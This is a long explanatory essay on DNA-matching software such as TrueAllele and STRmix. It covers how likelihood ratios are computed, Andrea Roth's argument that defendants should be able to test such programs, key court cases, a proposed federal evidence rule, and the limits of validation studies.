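# Andrea Roth on DNA-Matching Software and Defendants' Access to Its Source Code

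## How DNA-matching software works and why its code matters

Probabilistic genotyping uses software to interpret a DNA sample, usually a mixture from several people, by weighing possible genetic profiles by probability. Prosecutors use the results to tie a defendant to a gun, a door handle or a victim's clothing. *Probabilistic Genotyping Systems for Low-Quality and Mixture Forensic Samples*, a Federal Judicial Center guide for judges, lists the two programs most used in the United States as TrueAllele, from the company Cybergenetics, and STRmix, which forensic scientists in Australia and New Zealand developed. By its creator's count, STRmix alone had featured in more than 220,000 cases worldwide, a figure repeated in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022). The makers usually keep the source code, the human-readable instructions that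 make up the program, as a trade secret. A defendant's lawyers can therefore be barred from reading the code that produced the number linking him to a crime-scene sample, and defendants have gone to court to gain access.

Andrea Roth is a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and was a public defender in Washington, D.C., for nine years, according to her author page at Inquest. In *Machine Testimony* (2017), a Yale Law Journal article, she argues that a DNA-matching program makes claims of its own and that the defence must be able to test their credibility.

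### Markers, mixtures and drop-out

A forensic DNA test examines about twenty places in the genome, known as markers, where a short sequence repeats. The number of repeats varies from person to person. Each variant is called an allele and is named by its repeat count. Someone who inherited 11 repeats from one parent and 12 from the other has the genotype 11,12 at that marker. Someone who inherited the same count from both parents, such as 13,13, is homozygous there. The laboratory copies the markers millions of times, sorts the copies by length and plots them on a chart, where each allele appears as a peak. A peak's position identifies the allele, and its height roughly tracks the amount of DNA.

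One person's DNA gives at most two real peaks at a marker, and different laboratories reading a good sample of such DNA reach the same profile. Mixtures are harder to interpret because four peaks at a marker allow ten possible genotypes for any one contributor, and the chart doesn't show which allele came from whom. People also share alleles, so four contributors can look like two or three. The copying process adds "stutter", false peaks that usually sit one repeat below a real one and can be indistinguishable from the alleles of someone who left only a little DNA.

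Small samples make all of this worse. Laboratories needed thousands of cells in the 1990s, but now a few skin cells are enough. With so little material, which molecules get copied is a matter of chance. An allele in the sample may be missing from the result (drop-out), or a stray one may appear (drop-in), so a laboratory that tests the same weak mixture twice can get two different profiles. Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) report in *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that laboratories in two decades of comparison exercises reached a wide range of results from the same mixtures.

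Much of the disagreement comes from the rules that analysts apply to faint peaks. Under an older manual method, a peak above a set threshold counted as an allele. US guidelines of 2010 added a second, higher threshold, and if any allele at a marker fell between the two, the analyst left that marker out of the statistic. Perlin, Dormer and colleagues (2014), in *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence*, compared the methods on real cases. The match statistic averaged 6.68 million under the older manual method and 140 under the stricter one, which differs only in the second threshold. TrueAllele averaged 113 billion. However, Perlin heads the company that sells TrueAllele, the averages cover different numbers of comparisons, and a larger statistic is not necessarily more accurate.

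### The likelihood ratio

The programs report a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by its probability if an unknown person did instead. A ratio of 1,000 means that the data are a thousand times more probable if the suspect contributed than if an unknown person did. A ratio below 1 means that the data are more probable if the unknown person contributed, and a ratio of 1 means that they are equally probable either way.

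To get the odds that the suspect contributed DNA to the sample, a juror would have to multiply the ratio by the odds that seemed right before the DNA evidence. If those were one to a million, a ratio of a million would only make them even. Lawyers and experts often mistake the ratio itself for the probability that the suspect contributed, or even for the probability of guilt, an error known as the prosecutor's fallacy. Butler and colleagues explain the error by pointing out that a cow will have four legs, but an animal with four legs need not be a cow. Even if the DNA is certainly the suspect's, the jury still has to decide how it got there, since people shed DNA on what they touch and objects can carry it further.

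An example with made-up figures shows how the calculation works. At one marker the chart has peaks at 11, 12 and 13. The victim, whose DNA everyone expects to find, is 11,12. The suspect is 13,14. There is no peak at 14, so if the suspect contributed, his 14 must have dropped out. Suppose that 20% of the alleles in the population are 11, 20% are 12, 10% are 13 and 50% are something else. Let D be the probability that a single allele drops out. Assume that the victim's alleles always show, that there is no contamination, and that a homozygote drops out with probability D².

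If the suspect contributed, his 13 showed and his 14 did not, which has probability D(1 − D). If an unknown person contributed, that person must have carried a 13, and there are three ways to do so:

| Unknown person's genotype | Frequency | Probability of seeing only 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 13,13 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 1 − D² |
| 13 with 11 or 12 | 2 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 1 − D |
| 13 with any other allele | 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.10 | D(1 − D) |

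In the middle row the person's other allele hides under the victim's peaks, so it makes no difference whether it dropped out. Multiplying across and adding up gives the bottom half of the ratio:

LR = D(1 − D) ÷ [0.01(1 − D²) + 0.08(1 − D) + 0.1D(1 − D)]

With D at 0.1, the ratio is about 0.99, which is almost no evidence either way. With D at 0.5, it is about 3.4. If D is zero, the ratio is zero, and the missing 14 rules the suspect out. The difference grows when markers are combined. Ten independent markers like this one multiply to about 0.9 if D is 0.1 and to about 240,000 if D is 0.5. On the verbal scale that the US Department of Justice adopted in 2018, the second figure is "strong support" for the suspect's having contributed. Both calculations use the same peaks and the same suspect's genotype, and differ only in their assumption about drop-out.

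This calculation simplifies what some working programs do. In *Lab Retriever*, Inman, Rudin and colleagues (2015) describe an open-source program in which the analyst enters a value for D, preferably one estimated from peak heights in the laboratory's own test data. They advise trying a range of values. Their program also uses half of D² for the homozygote, because D² somewhat overstates how often both copies drop out. That adjustment alone would lower the illustration's 240,000 to about 200,000.

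A similar problem came to light in casework in 2009, when the police laboratory in Victoria, Australia, realised that it had been analysing samples with drop-out using a program whose formulae assumed there was none. Gill, Benschop and colleagues (2021) recount in *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* that when the laboratory redid its calculations, one likelihood ratio fell from 550 billion to 3. The state's police chief temporarily barred DNA evidence from court, and the effort to find a common replacement led to STRmix.

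### How TrueAllele and STRmix compute

In the illustration a peak is either present or absent, but TrueAllele and STRmix also use its height, which can be very informative. Perlin and colleagues give the example of a marker with two peaks about 600 units high, at 7 and 14, and two about 300 units high, at 10 and 12. The obvious explanation is that a 7,14 person left twice as much DNA as a 10,12 person. A manual method that ignores height has to treat all ten possible pairs as equally good explanations, and it gave a ratio of 4 for a minor contributor with 10,12. TrueAllele gave 10,12 a 98% probability and produced a ratio of 37.

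To use peak heights, a program needs a model of how a given set of people would produce a given chart. In STRmix, the model includes how much DNA each person left, how degraded it is and how well each marker copies. The program takes a trial set of these values, works out how tall every peak should be, including stutter, and then calculates how probable the observed heights are given those expectations. It allows for more relative variation in small peaks because chance affects them proportionately more. It calculates drop-out as the probability that a peak of a certain expected height falls below the detection threshold, so the user no longer has to enter a figure by hand.

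There are too many combinations of genotypes and amounts to try them all, so both programs use Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling, a kind of guided random walk. STRmix starts from an arbitrary guess. It picks a marker, tries a different set of genotypes there, changes the other values slightly and checks whether the new guess explains the peaks better. It moves to a better guess and sometimes accepts a worse one, which keeps it from getting stuck. After many thousands of moves, it discards the early ones and weights each set of genotypes by the share of the remaining time it spent on that set.

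The program then calculates the likelihood ratio as in the illustration, with the weights replacing the last column of the table. It multiplies each weight by the frequency of the genotypes and adds the products, once assuming that the suspect contributed and once assuming that an unknown person did. Because the walk is random, a second run on the same data gives a slightly different answer.

### The choices behind the number

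People make many decisions before the walk begins, some while designing the program and some while running it on a case. One is whether to set a height below which a peak counts as noise, and what that height should be. TrueAllele's designers chose not to set one.

The analyst usually also has to supply the number of contributors, which nobody knows for certain in casework. Gill and colleagues, who include developers of STRmix and of its rival EuroForMix, describe an exercise that drew 173 responses on one mixture of known make-up. In nine of them, the analyst wrongly excluded a true contributor because they had assumed one person too few. Recent versions of STRmix can take a range instead, such as three or four people.

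Drop-out and drop-in rates matter as much in practice as in theory. When laboratories analyzed the same mixture with LRmix, an older program that requires the user to supply these rates, their likelihood ratios ranged from 2,600 to 320 trillion. Gill and colleagues attributed the spread mainly to human choices, including those two rates and a correction for shared ancestry.

The frequencies depend on the reference population. Roth gives the example of a Black defendant who has long lived in Northern Ireland, for whom a British Afro-Caribbean database might be more suitable than the FBI's African-American one. The ratio also depends on who the "unknown person" might be. In a two-marker example that Butler and colleagues reproduce, the ratio is 1,144 if that person is unrelated to the suspect and 8 if he is the suspect's brother.

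Finally, someone has to decide how close to 1 a ratio can be before the laboratory calls the result inconclusive. On the Justice Department's scale, only a ratio of exactly 1 is "uninformative", and a ratio from 2 to 100 is "limited support". A laboratory that drew the line elsewhere could describe the same ratio to a jury differently.

Such things can lead two respected programs to different results, as they did in New York's 2016 prosecution of Nick Hillary. Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, examined a federal drug case in which both programs' results favoured the view that the defendant had not contributed to a sample. STRmix's result did so by a factor of 24, and TrueAllele's by a factor of between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. Thompson traced the gap to differences in thresholds, modelling and estimated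 mixture ratios, and to an ad hoc procedure that TrueAllele used at some markers. Butler and colleagues write that for any given sample "there is no single, true likelihood ratio", so such a gap does not necessarily mean that either program malfunctioned. This makes it more important to know which assumptions produced the ratio presented to the jury.

### Method and code

Both makers have published descriptions of their methods, with equations, in scientific journals. An outside statistician can read these and object to an assumption. But the programmers who turned the methods into code may have departed from the equations by accident or settled details that the articles leave open.

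The table in the illustration doubles the frequency of each unlike pair, because the 13 could have come from either parent. If a programmer forgot the doubling, the published formula and every assumption behind it would still be correct, but with D at 0.5 the ratio for one marker would be 6.25 instead of 3.4, and ten markers would give about 91 million instead of 240,000. The larger number would not look odd on a laboratory report. Real programs have contained errors too. Roth mentions one "minor miscode" in DNA software that affected the statistics in several cases.

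Gill and colleagues therefore treat checking the formulae, checking the code, and testing the finished program on samples as three separate jobs. Reading the code may expose a slip like the missing doubling or a setting that no article mentions, but Abebe and colleagues point out that it reveals little about how often the program errs unless the reader can also run it. The technology does not require secrecy. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* (2026) lists EuroForMix, whose code anyone can read, among the most widely deployed programs, alongside STRmix and TrueAllele.

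### The legal tests

Before trial, a judge may have to decide whether the jury can hear the program's result. Under the Frye test, which some states use, the method must be generally accepted by experts in its field. Under the Daubert test, which federal courts and most states use, the judge assesses the method's reliability by considering factors such as testing, peer review, error rates and acceptance. Under both tests, the argument tends to be about the method, and a judge can find a published model sound even if nobody outside the company has read the code that implements it.

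In pretrial discovery, the defence obtains information from the prosecution. A private company usually holds the source code, so defence lawyers may also need a subpoena, a court order that compels an outsider to produce it.

The Confrontation Clause of the Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, in practice by cross-examining them in court. The analyst who ran the program can testify and defend the settings she chose, but she can hardly answer questions about code she has never seen. Courts and scholars disagree about whether the clause gives the defence any right to examine the software.

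## Roth's argument that the software is a source to be tested

In *Trial by Machine* (2016), Roth studied how American criminal courts came to rely on mechanical proof in the hope of more objective verdicts. Her later article, *Machine Testimony*, is about what courts should do when a machine's result may be wrong and nobody in the courtroom would be able to tell.

Roth starts from the difference between physical evidence and testimony. If prosecutors show jurors a bloodstained knife, someone has to prove it is the knife the police found in the defendant's bag. After that, the jurors can look at it and judge what it proves. If a witness tells them she saw the defendant with a knife, they have to decide whether to believe her. She may be lying, speaking loosely, misremembering or mistaken about what she saw. Lawyers call these possibilities the "hearsay dangers", and cross-examination is supposed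 to bring them out.

Machines can fall on either side of this line. An email program only carries what a person wrote, and the laboratory device that copies a DNA sample by heating and cooling it makes no claim that a jury has to believe. A likelihood ratio is a claim that prosecutors want jurors to accept as correct, and jurors can't check it by looking at the printout. Its worth depends on whether the program that produced it deserves belief, which Roth calls the program's credibility. Roth's test is whether treating the output this way helps juries reach accurate decisions, so the argument doesn't require software to think or intend anything.

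Roth then argues that the analyst on the witness stand can only repeat the program's result. Roth calls such a witness a "mere scrivener", a phrase from a Supreme Court opinion. Cross-examining the analyst may look like scrutiny while the program that produced the number goes unexamined.

### The black box dangers

Roth's counterpart to the hearsay dangers is a set of three "black box dangers".

Falsehood by design means that someone built the machine to give false results, or that it learned to give them. Roth's examples come from outside forensics and include the Volkswagen engineers who programmed diesel cars to report misleading emissions during tests. In a hypothetical DNA equivalent, a software maker that depended on police contracts would set its program to round ratios up whenever they favoured the prosecution. Roth names no DNA program that anyone has caught doing this.

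Inarticulateness means that a result misleads people because they misunderstand it. One of Roth's DNA examples is a match statistic reported without the margin of error for the population frequencies, which are estimated from samples of people. Another is the word "inconclusive". John Buckleton, one of STRmix's developers, has testified that he treats any ratio between 0.001 and 1,000 as inconclusive, but on the Justice Department's scale a ratio of 50 would be "limited support".

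Analytical error covers coding mistakes, bad assumptions and bad inputs. The "minor miscode" that Roth mentions came to light in Queensland, Australia, and generally changed the reported statistics by no more than a factor of ten. In 2016 STRmix's makers acknowledged coding errors in how the program calculated the expected heights of dropped-out peaks, and said that these errors could only understate the case against a suspect. A program that works as intended can still produce misleading results, for instance if someone in the laboratory contaminates the crime-scene sample with the suspect's DNA, and reviewing the source code would not reveal the contamination.

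The documented errors in DNA software are all analytical errors, and the ones Roth describes were fairly small or, according to the software's makers, favoured defendants. There may be other errors that nobody has found.

### Why Roth wants neither the hearsay rule nor a ban

Roth disagrees with some defendants who have argued that a machine's output is its programmer's statement. If it were, it would be hearsay, and prosecutors would have to bring the programmer to court. Roth thinks designing a machine to report events is not the same as witnessing them. A federal appeals court made a similar point about technicians who tested a blood sample with a gas chromatograph. From their own knowledge, they could have said only what the machine printed, not whether the blood contained drugs.

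Roth compares the programmer to an expert witness's doctoral adviser, who shaped the expert's opinion and bears some responsibility for it, but whom nobody would call its author. Calling the software's output hearsay also makes the programmer's testimony seem sufficient, even though the programmer may not know about a bug in the code or what an operator typed in.

Roth also does not want a general rule that excludes risky machine evidence. The hearsay rule relies on the oath, physical confrontation and cross-examination, none of which suits a machine. Courts turned to machines partly because human witnesses are biased and forgetful, so a ban would exclude some of the most accurate evidence they have. It would also be very hard to draft, because a program like Google Earth can be complex and have secret code but still usually be right about where things are.

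Roth prefers measures that give jurors more information: design standards, access to the program before trial, evidence attacking its credibility at trial, jury instructions and corroboration. Roth suggests these measures without insisting on any of them. This makes the argument easy to accept in principle but harder to apply, since a judge who agrees with all of it still has to decide which measures a particular program needs.

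### The Hillary case

Roth's main example is the prosecution of Nick Hillary, a former college soccer coach, in upstate New York. In October 2011, someone strangled twelve-year-old Garrett Phillips in the Potsdam apartment he shared with his mother. His mother and Hillary had broken up a few months earlier. The police compared Hillary's DNA with dozens of samples from the scene and from the boy's body and clothing, and found no match. But the state police laboratory could neither include nor exclude Hillary as a contributor to one sample, a mixture from under the boy's fingernails.

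In 2013 the laboratory turned to Cybergenetics. Its head, Mark Perlin, reported the next year that TrueAllele had found "no statistical support for a match". Prosecutors indicted Hillary anyway, and in November 2015 one of them wrote to Buckleton, hoping to get a statistic. STRmix produced a likelihood ratio of 300,000. Roth takes this to mean that Hillary was 300,000 times likelier than someone chosen at random to be a contributor, which is an easy misreading of the software's output. The ratio compares how probable the DNA data are if he contributed with how probable they are if he did not.

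The judge held a hearing on STRmix in July 2016. Catena (2016) explains in *The People of the State of New York -against- Oral Nicholas Hillary* that STRmix needs six settings specific to the laboratory producing the data. A laboratory establishes them through internal validation, by testing the program on its own samples. The state police had never done this for STRmix, so Buckleton had to assemble settings from other sources. He entered a drop-in rate of zero, although a higher one would have helped Hillary. He used stutter data that, in his words, "did not serve the purpose". He called his approach "next best practice" and trusted the program to tolerate slight inaccuracies.

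On 26 August 2016 Catena excluded the STRmix result. He found that STRmix passed the Frye test because scientists generally accepted it, but prosecutors also had to show that the experts had applied it properly in this case, and they could not do so without internal validation. Roth's article dates the exclusion to September and attributes it to the Frye test. The ruling went against one laboratory's use of STRmix and left other laboratories free to use it. In September Catena refused to reconsider, and later that month Hillary was acquitted.

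The conflict between the programs doesn't show which was right. TrueAllele didn't clear Hillary. Catena called its results "inconclusive", whereas Cybergenetics' *New York judge again precludes STRmix from Hillary trial* (2016) claims that the program "showed that Hillary was not connected to the DNA evidence".

The conflict does show that general acceptance would have done little to help a jury choose between the two programs, since courts had admitted both many times. Nine years later a Queens judge, Gopee (2025), in *The People of the State of New York against Marvin Chartelain*, refused even to hold a Frye hearing on STRmix, though she left a request for special jury instructions to the trial court.

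The case is less helpful to Roth on the need for access to the source code. The STRmix result failed because of a human expert's answers about his settings, and the defence did not need the code to get them. But that expert had helped to create the program, and an ordinary laboratory analyst might not have known which settings were doubtful or how much error the program could tolerate.

Roth suggests that courts could require a second program to agree before a jury hears such a result, much as some states require corroboration of an accomplice's testimony. Roth writes that this rule would have ended the Hillary case before trial. That seems doubtful, because prosecutors went to trial even after losing the STRmix evidence.

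The rule would also have to define agreement. In the federal drug case that Thompson examined, both programs favoured the defendant, but one did so far more strongly than the other. The obvious second opinion on each program comes from its commercial rival, which has a strong incentive to look for mistakes but is not impartial. Four days after the Hillary hearing, Perlin (2016), in *STRmix v. Buckleton*, accused the other side of misinterpreting the DNA evidence.

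### Is a program a witness?

Legislators or judges could adopt or ignore all the measures described so far. Roth also argues that the Constitution may require some of them, because the Confrontation Clause gives defendants a right to confront "witnesses" and a DNA program can be one.

Roth's argument rests on history. In England, justices of the peace used to question witnesses in private, often at home, and write down their sworn statements. The Crown used these affidavits at trial in place of the witnesses. The affidavits could be mistaken, incomplete or slanted towards one version of events, and the accused had no way to test them. The framers of the Sixth Amendment wanted to stop this practice.

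Roth sees the same features in the secret software the state uses to accuse people. The software can replace testimony that a human expert would otherwise have to give and defend. Officials can shape the result, as a justice did by choosing his questions. In Roth's view, the Hillary prosecutor "shopped around" until a program included the suspect. Juries may also be too impressed by a number from a computer, as they once were by a formal document.

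The analogy has a gap, though, because an affidavit replaced a person who could have come to court, and prosecutors have no live version of TrueAllele to call. Roth therefore needs a broader idea of confrontation that guarantees a real chance to attack the source's credibility, whether or not that involves questioning it face to face. Roth calls this meaningful impeachment.

Roth's argument has some support in Supreme Court decisions. In *Maryland v. Craig* (1990), the Court let child victims testify by closed-circuit television and said the Confrontation Clause's central concern was ensuring that evidence is reliable by testing it rigorously. In *Jencks v. United States* (1957), it made prosecutors hand over their witnesses' earlier statements so that the defence could look for contradictions. Roth acknowledges that *Jencks* did not rest on the Sixth Amendment, and that the Court arguably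 abandoned *Craig*'s approach in *Crawford v. Washington* (2004).

The right might require less than an appearance at trial. A programmer could answer questions before a scientific commission each time the software changed, or the company could reply in writing to questions such as which population frequencies the program uses. In other cases the right might require more, including access to the source code.

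The main obstacle to Roth's argument is *Crawford*, which limits the Confrontation Clause to "testimonial" hearsay, and hearsay by definition comes from a person. The Court also described testimony as a solemn declaration made to prove a fact, which no program can make. Lower courts have used such reasoning to reject confrontation claims about breath tests, drug analyses, Google Earth and raw DNA results, and most scholars who have considered the question agree that only people can be witnesses. Roth replies that the clause is meant to stop the state from convicting defendants on impressive accusations they cannot test, so it doesn't matter whether the program understands its role.

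New York's highest court took up the question in *People v. Wakefield* (2022). John Wakefield had faced murder and robbery charges in Schenectady, and the trial judge let prosecutors use TrueAllele's results in *The People of the State of New York -against- John Wakefield* (Coccoma, 2015). Wakefield's lawyers never saw the source code. They argued that the code was the witness and that withholding it violated the Confrontation Clause. In 2019 an intermediate court agreed that the TrueAllele report was testimonial, but held that its statements were Perlin's, and Perlin, who had created the program, had testified. The highest court upheld the conviction. It reasoned that a lawyer cannot cross-examine source code, even if TrueAllele had some measure of artificial intelligence. It also accepted the finding that TrueAllele was generally accepted, although the defence had not seen the code.

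Roth and the judges agree that nobody can cross-examine a program. The judges took this as a reason to conclude that the code was not a witness, whereas Roth argues that the program should be tested in some other way. The judges' view fits existing doctrine better, since Roth's requires the Supreme Court to loosen *Crawford*'s definitions.

But *Wakefield* was an easy case in one respect, because Perlin testified. When a police laboratory runs the program itself, the witness may be a local analyst who has never spoken to him. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors cannot avoid the Confrontation Clause by having one expert relay an absent analyst's statements as the basis for an opinion. Defendants could try to extend *Smith* to require the programmer's presence, but only if the output counts as the programmer's statement, as the intermediate court held, rather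 than as nobody's.

### Judging the process

In *Beyond the Witness* (2019), Edward Cheng and Alex Nunn argue that evidence law pays too much attention to witnesses now that standardised processes produce much of the evidence. They say courts should examine the process itself, using tools such as disclosure and testing. A judge could then ask how well TrueAllele works without first having to call it a witness or decide whether Perlin speaks through it.

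Roth largely agrees in a response, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* (2023), which criticises evidence law's reliance on cross-examination in general. The criticism covers machines, tracking dogs and speakers who are absent from court, and even eyewitnesses and experts who do appear. For example, an honest but mistaken eyewitness may still seem credible after cross-examination. Roth dates the law's focus on questioning witnesses to the mid-nineteenth century, when cross-examination became a lawyer's skill and the main concern became insincerity, the human failing it exposes best. Roth suggests that a right to scrutinise machines might have been easier to argue for in 1823 than in 2023.

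In 2026 Roth cited Cheng and Nunn before the committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence, to support the point that when an expert relies on a computer method, the process is often "the main event".

### Proposed Rule 707

That committee, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, was considering a new rule for machine-generated evidence. The draft appears in its hearing papers, *Hearing on Proposed Amendments to Rule 609 and new Rule 707* (2026), along with written testimony from Roth and others. It applies when a party offers such evidence without an expert witness. If an expert giving the same conclusion would have to satisfy Rule 702, the federal rule that contains the Daubert standard, the machine's output would have to satisfy it too. The draft exempts "simple scientific instruments".

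The proposed rule aims to close a loophole. Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so a party can avoid it by leaving out the expert. The party then has to show little more than that the result is relevant and authentic, and since 2017 a written certificate has been enough to show authenticity. Roth's example is a 2023 federal case in California, in which the government tried to introduce data from phone-extraction software through a non-expert. An FBI examiner had sworn that using the software took about five minutes' instruction and that "[t]he software does all the work." The judge didn't allow this, but Roth warns that another judge might. Such attempts are still rare, and Roth suggested putting the rule aside for a year or two to see what happens in the courts.

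An expert usually presents DNA software's results to the jury, so Rule 702 already applies and the draft would change nothing in those cases. It would matter only if prosecutors tried to present a TrueAllele or STRmix likelihood ratio without an expert.

At the hearing on 29 January 2026, recorded in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Transcript of Proceedings* (2026), the committee's reporter asked Roth about the cost of litigating over algorithms. Roth answered that judges already apply Daubert to computer methods whenever an expert relies on one, and that the rule would only stop parties from evading it. Her answer is convincing for DNA programs, but it also means the rule would change little for them, since experts who rely on them already face Daubert.

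Roth's argument is less convincing for newer technology. Kaitlyn Stone, a litigation partner, predicted long reliability hearings and disputes with AI developers who would refuse to reveal their training data. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, feared that judges would start requiring Daubert hearings for phone timestamps.

Other critics thought the draft rule might encourage what it was meant to prevent. John Rosenthal, a lawyer at Winston & Strawn, said people would use it to get evidence admitted without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union wanted the rule to require an expert. Roth was willing to accept that requirement, but warned that judges would still need to examine the process rather than rely on an expert's assurance that the software is reliable.

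The rule was still a proposal when public comment closed on 16 February 2026. One alternative before the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which the Association for Justice favoured, would cover only machine learning. That version would not cover these programs, because, as Roth told the committee, TrueAllele has 170,000 lines of code but uses neither machine learning nor generative AI. Roth's redraft would replace "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusion" and drop the exemption for simple instruments, but it would still apply only when no expert testifies.

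Roth's proposed addition to the official note accompanying the rule is the change most likely to affect DNA evidence. It would instruct judges to consider whether independent researchers have been able to evaluate a program and whether its owner has disclosed enough about how it works. Roth wants the note to add that these factors also matter under Rule 702, which federal judges already apply when an analyst testifies about a likelihood ratio.

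## Whether validation studies can replace access to the code

The makers of DNA-matching software have a good argument against giving people access to the code. Their methods are already published and open to criticism. They say the finished program can be tested on samples whose contributors are known, much as a grocer can check a scale with known weights without taking it apart. Such a validation study tests the formulas, code and settings together, so a serious mistake in any of them should produce wrong answers. Reading the code checks only one of these, and a reader may miss the line that matters. If a program reliably separates contributors from non-contributors, a defendant seems to have little to gain from reading its code.

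How far this argument goes depends on what the studies tested.

### Two large studies

In *New York State TrueAllele Casework Validation Study* (2013), Perlin, Belrose and Duceman ran TrueAllele on 368 evidence items from 41 test cases, nearly all real cases already decided in court. Whenever human analysts had reached a result, the program's result matched theirs. The program also produced a match statistic for 81 mixtures, while the analysts had produced one for only 25 of them.

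To look for false matches, the researchers took the 87 profiles that TrueAllele had matched to someone and compared each with people from the other cases, who presumably had nothing to do with the sample. All 7,298 comparisons gave a likelihood ratio below 1, as they should have. The law professor David Kaye describes this test in *The New York Court of Appeals Returns to Probabilistic Genotyping Software* (2022) and concludes that TrueAllele was good at telling contributors from other people. But he points out that the study could not show whether the software's ratios were the right size.

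The study has other limits. Nobody knows for certain who contributed to a casework sample, so the researchers had to assume that the matched defendants had. The mixtures had no more than three contributors. The 7,298 comparisons reused the same 87 profiles, so they were not independent. Even if they had been, finding no false matches would only suggest a false-match rate below about 1 in 2,400.

The authors were not neutral either. Perlin was one of them, and his company, Cybergenetics, lists the New York State Police among the authors' affiliations. The police laboratory worked on the study. Of eight TrueAllele validation studies that Abebe and colleagues examined, Perlin was an author of seven and was thanked for his guidance in the eighth. A New Jersey court made a similar complaint in *State v. Pickett*.

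In a 2015 study by Cybergenetics and a California laboratory, the researchers made the DNA mixtures themselves, so they knew who the contributors were. According to Kaye, when there was plenty of DNA, TrueAllele gave all 20 true contributors to two-person mixtures a ratio of at least 1. With five people and a fifth as much DNA, it wrongly gave 19 of 50 true contributors a ratio below 1. False inclusions were much rarer. In the worst group, about 1 in 1,150 randomly generated profiles got a ratio above 1, and the highest ratio was 1,592.

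The largest STRmix study was a reply to a 2016 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council had accepted such programs only for mixtures of up to three people in which the suspect had supplied at least 20% of the DNA. In *Internal validation of STRmix™* (Bright, Richards and colleagues, 2018), 31 laboratories supplied 2,825 mixtures of three to six people, along with their own settings and estimates of the number of contributors. Staff at the New Zealand institute that employs some of STRmix's developers then compared each mixture with its true contributors and with 10,000 simulated non-contributors. For both groups, the likelihood ratios moved closer to 1 as the amount of DNA fell and the number of contributors rose, as they should in a sound program, because poor data should produce weak evidence.

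The developers did not choose the mixtures or leave out any results, which makes this study more convincing than one in which the maker picks the samples. But they led the study, and 28 of the 31 laboratories were already using STRmix in casework. Laboratories often made many mixtures from the DNA of a few people, typically their own staff, so the 2,825 mixtures came from only 351 groups of people, and just 14 of those groups had five members. The simulated non-contributors were unrelated strangers with profiles drawn from one set of Caucasian frequencies, but an innocent suspect may belong to another population or be the true contributor's brother.

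### What outsiders can check

The final version of NIST's review, published in December 2024, partly supports the developers. Butler and colleagues call probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for interpreting mixtures, but they say that good results across many kinds of samples don't show that the program is reliable in a particular case. An expert assessing a case needs test results from samples about as complex as the one in dispute.

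Those results are often hard to get. The reviewers found internal validation summaries from only 16 US laboratories, and most left out details outsiders would need, such as the individual ratios. Some laboratories offered to show the NIST team their data privately, but the team declined because the public would then have had to trust NIST instead of the laboratories. Accreditation doesn't show how well the program performed, because auditors check only whether a laboratory has carried out each required kind of study. The developers are therefore asking defendants to accept test results in place of code when much of the test data is private too. Gill and colleagues note that the defence can see a compiled account of STRmix's models and validation work if it signs a non-disclosure agreement.

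Comparing programs gives some idea of how much the choice of software matters. Butler and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Greenspoon and colleagues, who made 152 comparisons using TrueAllele and STRmix on the same 48 mixtures. In 52% of them, the two programs' likelihood ratios were within a factor of 100. In 26%, they differed by a factor of at least 10,000. Greenspoon's team thought that only 9% of the differences would affect the conclusion about a person, partly because they treated any ratio between 0.001 and 1,000 as uninformative. The widest gap came from a four-person mixture with a degraded minor contributor, for which TrueAllele's ratio was about 1 in 13 million and STRmix's was about 1.3 million.

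Results can vary even with one program. When three laboratories ran STRmix on identical files with matching settings, more than 92% of the likelihood ratios stayed within a factor of ten. Changing the settings can make a larger difference. *The impact of parameter variation in the quantification of forensic genetic evidence*, published in 2025, reports that changing how STRmix models drop-in shifted the ratio by a factor of ten or more in 6% of cases with two estimated contributors and 17% of cases with three. In a recent proficiency test, where participants chose their own assumptions and software, the reported ratios for a four-person mixture ranged from 100 to 10²⁸.

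### Calibration

One of Roth's two objections to relying on validation studies is that the test samples may be easier than casework. This objection was stronger in 2017 than it is now, because the STRmix study included many mixtures with small contributions of DNA. PROVEDIt, a public collection that researchers use to compare programs, has 5,160 mixture profiles, many from DNA that its creators deliberately damaged. But those profiles come from only 37 combinations of people. Most proficiency tests for analysts still use simple two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA.

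The other objection is that a validation study can count false inclusions but can't check the accuracy of a likelihood ratio, because there is no true value to compare it with. That is correct for a single ratio. If a program reports 10,000 for a known contributor, the ratio is above 1, as it should be, but no measurement will show that it should have been 1,000.

Researchers can check a large set of ratios, however, much as they can check a weather forecaster by counting how often it rained on the days she gave a 70% chance. A program is well calibrated if, for example, a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 is about a thousand times more common among contributors than among non-contributors. Suppose a laboratory makes a million comparisons with each group, and 20,000 of the contributors get a ratio of about 1,000. About 20 of the non-contributors should get it too. If 200 do, the ratio should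 have been about 100, and the program is overstating the evidence tenfold.

Good calibration also limits false inclusions. In a well-calibrated program, non-contributors get a ratio of 1,000 or more at most a thousandth as often as contributors do, so no more than 1 in 1,000 non-contributors can get one. According to Kaye, Perlin's team compared TrueAllele's results in the Virginia casework study with 10,000 random profiles, and fewer than 1 comparison in a million gave a ratio above 1,000. That is well within the limit, but the check is lenient, because a program could pass it and still get the size of its larger ratios wrong.

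Kaye and two co-authors once used a calibration check to find a problem in another field, paternity testing. They compared the ratios computed in the tests with how often those ratios occurred among apparently true and false fathers. The computed and observed figures diverged above a ratio of about 80.

Very large likelihood ratios are the hardest to check. Testing whether a ratio of a billion is right takes more than a billion comparisons with non-contributors, or a statistical shortcut called importance sampling, which deliberately generates the rare profiles most likely to score high and then corrects for their overrepresentation. A program can also appear well calibrated overall when its errors cancel out, for example if it overstates ratios for faint samples and understates them for good ones. Checking faint samples separately addresses this, but leaves fewer samples to count.

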